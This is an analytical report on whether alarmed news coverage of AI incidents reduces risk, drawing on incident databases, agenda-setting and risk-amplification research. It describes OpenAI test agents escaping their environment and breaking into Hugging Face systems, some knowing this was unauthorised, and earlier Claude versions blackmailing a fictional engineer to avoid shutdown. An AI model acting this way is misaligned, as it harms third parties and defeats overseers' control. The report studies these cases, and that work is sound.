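# Whether alarmed media coverage of AI incidents helps or hinders risk reduction

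## What alarmed coverage is and what it would mean for it to help

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive cars, draft legal filings, screen benefit claims and talk with people. These systems sometimes fail, and some failures hurt someone. Most of the public hears about these failures through the news, which often presents them as signs of a larger danger. Researchers and journalists disagree about whether this kind of reporting makes AI safer.

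Those who think alarmed coverage helps argue that people can't fix faults they don't know about. Daniel Atherton, an editor of a public catalogue of AI failures, told TIME magazine, "Without tracking failures, we can't fix them" (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) add in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* that journalists do not work for the companies they cover, so they can publish what a company would rather keep quiet. Their examples include investigations of COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending, and of the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm.

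Critics think the press misleads people by focusing on danger. *Dream machine* (2026), a study of the creative economy, collects some of their complaints. Zachary Lipton, a professor of machine learning, dismissed media coverage of AI as "sensationalised crap". The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that "AI panic" in journalism draws attention away from algorithmic discrimination and AI's energy use.

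Part of the disagreement over alarmed coverage arises because people have different articles in mind. An investigation of a fraud algorithm and a headline about killer robots can both alarm readers, and a person can consistently welcome the investigation and deplore the headline. The rest of the disagreement is about what effects the coverage has, which evidence can help resolve.

### Incidents and hazards

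An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted in a way its operators did not intend. An AI hazard is an event or condition that could have led to such harm but did not. Researchers who count these events often rely on two public collections, which distinguish incidents from hazards differently.

The AI Incident Database, which Atherton helps edit, counts both alleged harm and near harm as incidents. Under the rules in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), near harm means that something outside the system prevented the injury. For example, a robot starting to move dangerously is an incident if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Editors separately file dangers that have not yet produced an event as "issues".

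The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* requires an incident to involve actual harm, such as an injury, a breach of rights or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and classes an event that could plausibly have led to such harm as a hazard. The robot that the worker switched off is therefore an incident in one collection and a hazard in the other. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) expected "hazard" to become the dominant word and planned to align the database's "issues" with it. A model that disobeys its instructions in a laboratory test without hurting anyone is normally not listed as an incident in either collection,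 although it fits the broader definition.

Both collections depend on the press. The OECD's monitor takes its material from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. The AI Incident Database also accepts court filings and regulators' notices, but most of its sources are news reports. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined these collections with a third, the AIAAIC repository, to produce a set of 9,705 news articles.

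An event must pass several filters to reach such a list, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was behind it and keep a record. The record must reach a person who reports it, and the database must pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. A chatbot that shocks American users and goes viral passes easily. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country outside the English-speaking world may never appear, because no single victim has the money to pursue the case.

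Other work that uses the same data has the same gaps. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), the databases give too much weight to large, English-speaking companies. The 1,331 cases of harm to children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) probably underrepresent slow harms, since a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that a newspaper can report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) raises a similar worry about technical incidents in which nobody dies, including cases where an AI system covertly pursues aims its operators did not set.

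Comparing alarmed coverage with incident counts to see whether it tracks real danger is circular, because the counts come largely from news reports.

### Tone, volume and accuracy

Alarmed coverage is reporting that stresses danger and urgency through its tone, amount or prominence, whether or not it is accurate. A report can be right about what happened and still wrong about how dangerous it was.

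These properties vary independently. In the Dutch scandal, the authorities took many of the accused families' children into foster care, so a furious article about it would have been alarmed and correct. A calm article that repeated an official assurance that the software worked well would have been wrong. The AI Incident Database's editors try to remove the alarmed tone from stories by writing brief, neutral summaries, avoiding the source's rhetoric and marking unproven claims with words such as "reportedly". They do not rule on whether every claim is true.

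People often mistake volume for danger. Reports of AI incidents in the database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 passed the total for 2024, according to Booth. Atherton told Booth that part of the rise reflects closer media scrutiny. Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count mixes together, and a simple product shows how they combine:

recorded incidents = share of incidents that get reported × amount of AI use × harm per use

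If AI use doubles and the press reports twice as large a share of incidents, the number of reported incidents quadruples even though the risk per use hasn't changed.

Their own case study has an even larger jump. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two matching entries, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 they found twelve, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Only six of the twelve described individual people. Three reported safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about ChatGPT users. The harm may well have grown, but the jump from two cases to at least ten thousand doesn't show by how much.

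### From a report to less harm

Publishing an alarming story does not reduce risk by itself. The usual account of how it might help is that readers become more concerned and see AI as a more important issue, governments or companies then act, and their action reduces harm. Public reaction can grow or shrink along the way, which risk researchers call social amplification.

The scandal over Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, followed much of this course. After an update in late December 2025, users made sexualised images of real women and minors, by one estimate at a rate of 6,700 an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, and xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked the editing of real people into revealing clothing. Booth attributes xAI's changes to the uproar, but these events don't show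 how far the number of abusive images fell, or whether regulators would have moved as fast on a quiet complaint.

Concern and salience are different steps in the chain. Concern is how worried people say they are about a risk when asked about it. Salience is how highly they rank it against other issues. Gallup (2026) measures salience with an open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" A person can call AI very worrying in one survey and answer "prices" to Gallup. The difference matters because politicians have limited time and tend to spend it on what voters rank highly.

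The best-known research on salience is about agenda-setting, the influence of the press on which issues people think are important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw tested this idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much space, time and prominence nine news sources gave each issue. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the ranking by major news coverage almost perfectly, with a correlation of +.967, where +1 is a perfect match.

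McCombs and Shaw warned that this did not prove the effect. They had compared voters as a group with news sources as a group, without matching any individual's priorities to what that person read. The press might also have been following the voters' interests. Ten years later, according to *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, scholars still disagreed about which way the influence ran.

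Later experiments showed that coverage can cause people to talk about an issue. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects on dates the researchers chose at random, so prior public interest could not explain the results. Discussion of each broad policy area on Twitter rose by about 62.7% of a normal day's volume, adding 13,166 posts over a week. Talking about an issue is close to salience, though posting about it on Twitter is not the same as ranking it among national problems.

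Evidence that news coverage convinces people a danger is real does not show that it changes which laws they want. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments run with Focus Online, a large German news site. About 15,000 participants in all were randomly assigned to true or false stories on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. The stories strongly changed participants' factual beliefs but had almost no effect, at least in the short term, on their political attitudes or policy preferences.

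Those experiments varied accuracy, not alarm, and framing may work differently. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, includes a 2021 study in which people who saw AI presented as progress supported AI-related policies more, while people who saw it presented as a risk supported them less. But lower support for a policy about AI is not the same as demand for safer AI.

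Politicians' reactions are equally uneven. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, compared 19 studies of whether the news shapes what politicians attend to. Almost half found a strong influence and four found hardly any. The strong results came from studies of speeches, press briefings and other public statements, while studies of laws and budgets found much less influence. A minister's promise to act on AI after a week of bad headlines is therefore weak evidence that a rule will follow.

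A report can also reduce harm without changing public opinion. For example, an engineer may read about a failure at another company and fix the same fault in their own system. The AI Incident Database's stated purpose is to make similar incidents less likely, and a sober description would serve that purpose as well as an alarmed one.

### Hits, false alarms and the right comparison

Coverage also has to raise alarm about the right cases. Its hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that draw a warning, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that draw one. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 reports of strange AI behaviour reach two newsrooms and 10 of them point to a serious danger.

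| Newsroom | Alarms on the 10 dangerous cases | Alarms on the 90 harmless cases | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 8 | 18 | 80% | 20% | 8 of 26 (31%) |
| Cautious | 5 | 4 | 50% | 4% | 5 of 9 (56%) |

The eager newsroom catches most of the dangers, but more than two-thirds of its alarms are false because harmless cases are so much more common. Its critics and defenders can therefore both be right about its record. Choosing between the newsrooms depends on how bad each kind of error is. The eager one catches three more dangers and raises 14 more false alarms, so it does better only if missing a danger is more than about 4.7 times as bad as a false alarm. People who expect AI failures to be catastrophic will set that ratio far higher, while people who think each false alarm uses up public trust will set it lower.

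Nobody can fill in this table for real AI coverage. Databases that draw on the news miss dangerous cases that no one reported, so the hit rate has no reliable denominator. The false-alarm rate is just as hard to measure, because when no harm follows a warning, the warning may have been wrong or may have prompted someone to fix the problem.

Whether alarmed coverage helps depends on the alternative, such as silence or sober coverage that gives the same facts in measured language. An alarmed story may do more good than silence but less than a sober story, so comparing coverage with no coverage is not enough to settle the question. King, Schneer and White made that comparison, while McCombs and Shaw measured space and prominence. Neither study isolates tone. However, Walgrave and Van Aelst suggest that clear reporting that points to a solution may move politicians more than less dramatic coverage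 full of "ifs and mights". If so, sober reporting on an uncertain technology may lose some influence by being accurate.

The alternative to alarmed coverage of an AI failure can be no coverage, and then there is often no public record that the failure happened. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have become safer partly through systematic incident reporting, which does not depend on press coverage. But Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring AI-specific incident reports, and New York's does not take effect until 2027. The European reports go to authorities with no mandate to publish them, and the American laws cover only a handful of leading developers and require no public disclosure. Most AI failures fall outside all three laws.

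## How an incident grows or shrinks in public

When an AI failure becomes public, people may react far more strongly, or far more weakly, than the harm alone would suggest. The best-known explanation comes from research on pollution and nuclear power. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why risks that technical experts consider minor often cause strong public concern and serious consequences. They also noted that the public showed little interest in well-documented dangers such as smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt. They called the growth of a reaction amplification and its shrinkage attenuation.

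Technical experts usually calculate a risk by multiplying an event's probability by the size of its consequences. By that measure, a danger that kills one person every year and a danger that kills a hundred people once a century are equal. Most people do not see them as equal, because they also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can control it, how familiar it is and whether it could end in catastrophe.

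### From an event to its ripples

The process starts with a risk event, such as an accident or the discovery of a leak. Most people learn about the event through signals, or pieces of information about it, and one message can carry several kinds of meaning. In a report on a factory's emissions, the amount released each day is a fact, the claim that it threatens health is an inference, and the claim that it exceeds the permitted level is a judgement against a standard. A phrase such as "big business" adds a symbol. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols is the single most powerful way to strengthen or weaken a message.

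Signals then pass through "amplification stations", which include the scientists who assess the risk, the organisations that manage it, the news media, campaign groups, public agencies, and people's friends and colleagues. Each station takes in only part of a signal, interprets that part and sends out a new message, so the signal can change both on the way in and on the way out.

Four features of the information about a risk affect how much the perceived risk grows. Heavy coverage draws attention whether or not it is accurate. Public disputes between experts make people doubt that anyone understands the danger. Dramatic details stick in the memory. Some words call up images, as "nuclear" calls up mushroom clouds. Personal conversation can have a similar effect without press coverage. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed information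 about a controversial topic along a chain, and the perceived risk grew along the way.

People judge a risk using mental shortcuts, their own values and cues from the groups they belong to, as well as the information they receive. If the risk becomes part of a political fight, each side hardens its view and recruits supporters. People may also start to avoid a place or technology that has a bad reputation.

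These responses have effects that spread beyond the source of the incident. In the 1980s Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. A failure at one AI company could hurt its competitors in the same way.

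The public reaction to an incident can make the original danger smaller or larger. Heightened concern may bring better training, closer monitoring and stricter rules, while muted concern can hold back protection that people need. But a strong reaction can also increase the danger. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, operators around the world shut down and restarted nuclear plants more often for safety checks, even though stopping and starting are the riskiest phases of running a plant.

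### Why a small accident can alarm people

Kasperson and colleagues drew on work that one of them, the psychologist Paul Slovic, had published a year earlier. It showed that people react partly to what an event suggests about the future, which researchers call its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may disturb few people beyond the victims' families, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great concern if people take it to mean that nobody fully understands or controls the system.

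This reaction can be reasonable. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an observer thinks a new technology has a 10% chance of being poorly controlled and a 90% chance of being well controlled. If it is poorly controlled, it has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year, and if it is well controlled, a 0.1% chance. The observer's overall estimate is then about 0.6% a year. Then a minor accident happens that was ten times as likely if the technology is poorly controlled. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the chance of poor control rises to about 53%. The chance of disaster rises to about 2.7% a year, more than four times the earlier estimate, even if the accident hurt nobody.

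The strength of an accident as evidence of poor control depends on how much more likely it is in a poorly controlled system than in a well-controlled one. If it is equally likely in both, it is not evidence of poor control, and the alarm is misplaced.

### The OpenAI agents that left their test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models worked as agents, taking actions on computers by themselves, and OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got out of the controlled environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They obtained limited private data. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its products or its own customers' data.

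Hugging Face sent the first signal on 16 July, when it disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) came forward and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". The company responsible was thus one of the first amplification stations and supplied some of the strongest language.

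News organisations described the incident as an AI going rogue. The next day, the German broadcaster DW published an agency-based report titled *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), although OpenAI's post does not contain the word "rogue". By then the word had also appeared in the human-resources trade press, in Human Resources Director's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing* (2026). In August the incident reached network television in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026), in which the chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it "very weird and unprecedented". A Fortune (2026) reporter compared Hugging Face's 23-page account to a science-fiction novel.

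Kervin (2026) read the same signal differently, stressing in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem* that nobody had told the models not to do it. OpenAI's August account contains evidence for both readings. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the break-in was probably unauthorised and carried on anyway, which is hard to describe as obedience, while others declined to take part. OpenAI also found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. Missing safeguards therefore explain much of what happened, and the phrase "went rogue" omits them.

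Executives at other AI companies also shaped the public response to the incident. Fortune (2026) reported their demands for more details three days after OpenAI came forward. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on 26 August, together with an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". In September, coverage turned to whether the company had been open, with headlines such as *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026).

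Politicians then took up the incident. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry, called OpenAI's decisions "reckless" and cited public warnings from that month that AI could cause human extinction (Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) appeared within a day.

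OpenAI made substantial changes after the incident. It paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and moved staff to security and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). It also began to require automated monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning during training and during tests that involve software tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI attributes these steps to the incident and to the abilities of its next model. It had already announced stricter controls in its post of 21 July, before most of the coverage appeared, so the coverage can't have caused all of the changes.

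Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI paused training again in late September after agents escaped a second time. The security upgrades OpenAI had made since July had not been enough.

Kasperson and colleagues listed five messages that give an event a high signal value, each with an example. All five have a parallel in the OpenAI case.

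| Message | Example from 1988 | Parallel in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A new and possibly catastrophic risk has emerged | Report that industrial gases are depleting the ozone layer | OpenAI calls the incident "unprecedented" |
| The managers are not in control | Waste spreads beyond a hazardous waste site | Agents escape in July and again in September |
| The managers are concealing the risk | Officials resign over matters of conscience | Collins reports that OpenAI hid an earlier event |
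| The experts do not understand the risk | Scientists dispute the validity of a health study | Delangue calls the incident "very weird" |
| The managers do not care who gets hurt | Regulators describe a water contaminant as a very low risk | Hawley calls OpenAI's decisions "reckless" |

Months of headlines and a Senate inquiry followed a theft of limited data, which was strong amplification relative to the damage done. The reaction looks much closer to proportionate given what the incident suggested about OpenAI's control over its agents, and the second escape supports that view.

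### The Dutch benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal went through the same steps, and for years it looked smaller to the public than it was. The tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded that they repay everything they had received. An algorithm that helped choose whom officials checked treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes or jobs.

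The harm came through thousands of separate letters, each of which looked like a private dispute over money, so there was no single event to report. Only the tax authority knew how many letters it had sent, and it had no interest in drawing attention to them. It also stigmatized the parents by treating them as fraudsters. Most parents could not have known that an algorithm had helped select them, so hardly anyone could describe the problem as an AI failure.

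Institutions that might have amplified the signal weakened it. Until 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's harsh reading of the law, which gave journalists and politicians a reason to think the authority was right. When the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of a group of more than 200 families in 2017, the public hardly reacted. Benefit recovery is a familiar bureaucratic process, like the trains in Slovic's comparison, so each case had little signal value.

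Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws pursued the Dutch childcare benefits scandal from 2018 and showed that the individual disputes formed a pattern. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) credits investigative journalists with helping to expose it. A parliamentary inquiry found "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Coverage years earlier would probably have spared many families.

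The scandal is also an unusual case of attenuation, because the harm eventually came to light. Nobody can document a harm that stays hidden for good, so the known cases understate how often attenuation happens.

### Objections to the framework

Kasperson and colleagues wrote that there is no such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk, although the word "amplification" suggests that a risk has a correct size which the public distorts. In their view, public response is part of what determines how large a risk is. A reactor accident that kills nobody but bankrupts a utility has done real damage, and a calculation that counts only deaths leaves it out.

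This reply doesn't fully succeed, because their central puzzle still starts from risks that experts consider minor, as does Kasperson's restatement 24 years later, *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (2012). It is safer to treat the expert estimate as a reference point that may itself be wrong. Even that is difficult for AI. Experts can roughly agree on how many people radon kills, but they disagree enormously about how dangerous an escaped AI agent is, so a risk that one expert considers amplified can seem neglected to another.

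A second weakness is that the framework explains reactions more easily than it predicts them. Once the public has reacted, panic can be labelled amplification and indifference attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues called their work "a fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict responses to new risks. A follow-up study, *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, examined 128 hazard events and found that amplification strongly shaped their social and economic impacts and was systematically related to characteristics of the risks and events. That is better than explaining each case afterwards, but finding a pattern in past events is easier than forecasting the next one. In July 2026, an observer could have used the framework to see that the OpenAI incident had the makings of a big story, but not to predict whether the story would last a week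 or three months.

The press may also matter less than the framework implies. Kasperson and colleagues cited a study that found a correlation between people's estimates of the main causes of death and how much coverage each cause gets, but this could have other explanations. Wåhlberg and Sjöberg reviewed the research in 2000 and concluded that the media affected people's risk perception less than was generally supposed, especially their perception of personal risk.

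Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. But it was 40% in 2023, so it can reach that level without an incident like the one at OpenAI.

Defenders can answer that news coverage is only one station among several, and that ripples don't always need a change in public perception. OpenAI paused its training and senators sent their questions without waiting for polls to show a shift in public opinion. The objection seriously weakens the claim that alarmed coverage works by frightening the public, but it does less damage to the claim that coverage works by reaching the few people who can act.

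### When the coverage becomes training data

Kasperson and colleagues allowed for ripples that change the physical risk itself, and AI has an unusual one. Language models learn from text, much of it from the internet, so reports about misbehaving AI can end up in the text that trains later models. If that text mostly shows AI systems deceiving people, a model acting as an AI assistant may deceive people too. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment is behaviour that a model's developers did not intend.

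They tested the idea by training four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out text about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which removed about 9% of the main body of text. The other two used ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One version's documents showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

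The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting because, for example, it would help the AI avoid being shut down. They had written the synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions, with thousands of documents for each. They used the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to test whether any effect spread to situations the documents did not cover.

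| What the model read | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on extra stories of misaligned AI made the model somewhat worse in the situations they described but not in others. Stories of well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which extended to situations they didn't describe. Filtering out ordinary discussion of AI also helped, so that discussion does some harm, but adding good examples helped more.

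After this stage, developers train models further to be helpful and safe before releasing them, so Tice and colleagues did the same. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad stories throughout now did better than the ordinary one too, perhaps because early exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier to train away. But bad stories added only late in training caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices. These results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, so they may not hold for agents with access to real systems.

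Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found something similar in a larger model. In a test, earlier versions of Claude had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suspected that the model was falling back on expectations about AI that it had learned from science fiction. They trained it on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories of AI systems behaving admirably, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This shows that good stories help, but not that bad stories caused the blackmail, because the researchers did not remove any.

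Anthropic's explanation for Claude's blackmail threats was overstated as it spread. The company wrote on X that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Silicon Canals (2026) reported science fiction as a proven cause, then corrected the claim on 3 October.

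Neither experiment isolated the effect of news reports. The synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues used included news articles, but also research papers, lectures, film plots and science fiction, and the researchers did not measure the effect of each type. They also aimed thousands of documents at each test question, while real news covers whatever goes wrong. The direct evidence that alarmed reporting makes models more dangerous is therefore weak. If the effect does matter in larger models, developers can counter it without any change in how journalists write. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding stories of well-behaved AI during only the last tenth of the main training, without removing discussion of misbehaving AI.

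## Whether alarm about some AI risks crowds out others

Weiss-Blatt complains that "AI panic" crowds out other risks, meaning that warnings of future catastrophe draw attention away from discrimination and AI's energy use. This is most plausible if warnings about extinction take up much of the news, and several researchers have measured what the news contains.

### What newspapers print about AI

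Early studies mostly found that news coverage of AI was enthusiastic. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, then director of Oxford's Reuters Institute, describes Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors' review of 30 studies. Most of those studies found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". In a British study from 2018, nearly 60% of articles on AI centred on an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. Researchers in Canada found that newspapers there treated AI mainly as business news and gave critics little room.

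Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, found a more cautious press in North America. They collected 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were mainly about AI, and the other 4,000, which matched the search terms but were mainly about something else, served as a comparison. Two language models wrote out the moral of each article and reduced it to keywords. North American articles on AI stood out for keywords such as "skepticism", "exploitation" and "greed", and had fewer such as "progress", "prosperity" and "cooperation".

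North American newspapers may be more negative in general, and Piper and Pearman concluded that this explains much of the caution in the region's AI coverage. They estimated that 33.1% of North American AI articles were negative, against 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions, but the share was even higher, at 40.8%, among the North American comparison articles. When they allowed for the tone of each article, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0.

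That conclusion is less certain than it looks from the figures. Piper and Pearman asked the models how each story represented AI, an odd question to ask about articles on other subjects, so the comparison may not measure general gloom well. And if an article is negative because its writer worries about AI, adjusting for tone removes part of the concern they wanted to measure.

The newer finding that the North American press is cautious is consistent with the earlier studies, because many of those cover the years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and about two-thirds of the North American AI articles in the newer sample were neutral or positive. Coverage also varies by period and country. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a study of *The New York Times* from 1986 to 2016, which found that coverage was mostly optimistic but became more critical, and another of Chinese state-aligned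 media, which hardly mentioned risk.

Cautious articles about AI are rarely about extinction. Allaham and colleagues, in a study of 27 countries, examined 16,312 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that reported at least one negative effect of AI. They counted how many mentioned each kind of risk, and one article could mention several.

| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
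|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, toxic speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water use | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risks. Even if each had replaced an article about some other harm, the loss would have been one article in fourteen. Weiss-Blatt's case is stronger on energy, because existential risks appeared in nearly four times as many articles as environmental risks did.

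These figures are rough. A language model sorted the risks, and in a test sample it put about 15% of them into plainly wrong categories. Counting articles also gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 20. The data stop almost two years before September 2026, when the share may have been much higher.

The risks that seem neglected vary by country. In a separate study of six countries, Allaham and colleagues found that 44.6% of South African articles on AI's negative effects covered socioeconomic and environmental risks, compared with 25.1% of Israeli ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 25.9% of Israeli articles and 15.5% of Indian ones. Over-reliance on AI and its unsafe use received the least coverage, at 9.3% overall, though this category is the closest to the harm in the many chatbot suicide cases recorded in the incident databases a year later.

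Coverage also varies with an outlet's politics. American outlets on the right wrote about discrimination more often than those on the left (36.1% of articles against 24.9%), but many of their examples were of bias against conservatives. They covered socioeconomic and environmental risks less often than centre-right outlets did (25.7% against 40.2%). Across the 27 countries, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental risks less often (0.7% against 2.4%). Crowding out would produce a pattern like this, but the simpler explanation is that editors with different politics care about different things.

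A falling share of coverage is weak evidence of neglect. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes take a growing share of the reports, some take a shrinking share, and some come and go. Because shares add up to 100%, one theme's share can't grow unless another's shrinks, even if every theme gets as many stories as before. Suppose newspapers print 100 stories about AI incidents one year, 20 of them on privacy, and 300 the next year, 30 of them on privacy. Privacy's share falls from 20% to 10%, although the number of privacy stories grows by half.

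According to a note on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The rest of the coverage, which reported no incident or hazard, has grown faster. If the older studies are still a guide, much of it is about products and business. A story about a biased hiring tool may therefore be more likely to lose its place to a product launch than to a warning about extinction.

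### The distraction argument

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". An editorial in *Nature* that year urged the opposite: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later *The Washington Post* called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk", according to *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public discussion of such dangers.

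1. Warnings about extinction take up public attention.
2. Attention is limited, so what goes to extinction comes out of what would have gone to present harms.
3. Harms that get less attention get less action, so present harms go neglected.

The warnings took up attention, though more among politicians than in newspapers. In 2023 the subject reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, and in November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. A count of newspaper articles doesn't measure this political attention, so a subject covered in seven per cent of articles may have taken up a much larger share of ministers' time.

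In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) doubt that talk of extinction caused the effects critics blame on it. They found four such effects in the critics' writing and asked whether each one happens, whether extinction talk causes it and whether it would distract anyone.

- **Hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. The success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than warnings of doom do.
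- **Executives dominating policy debates.** Executives are prominent, but they also were in debates over tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down. Academics, politicians and charities signed the 2023 statement too.
- **Companies steering discussion towards the future.** The evidence is thin. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images in early 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.
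- **Politicians writing laws for future systems.** In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

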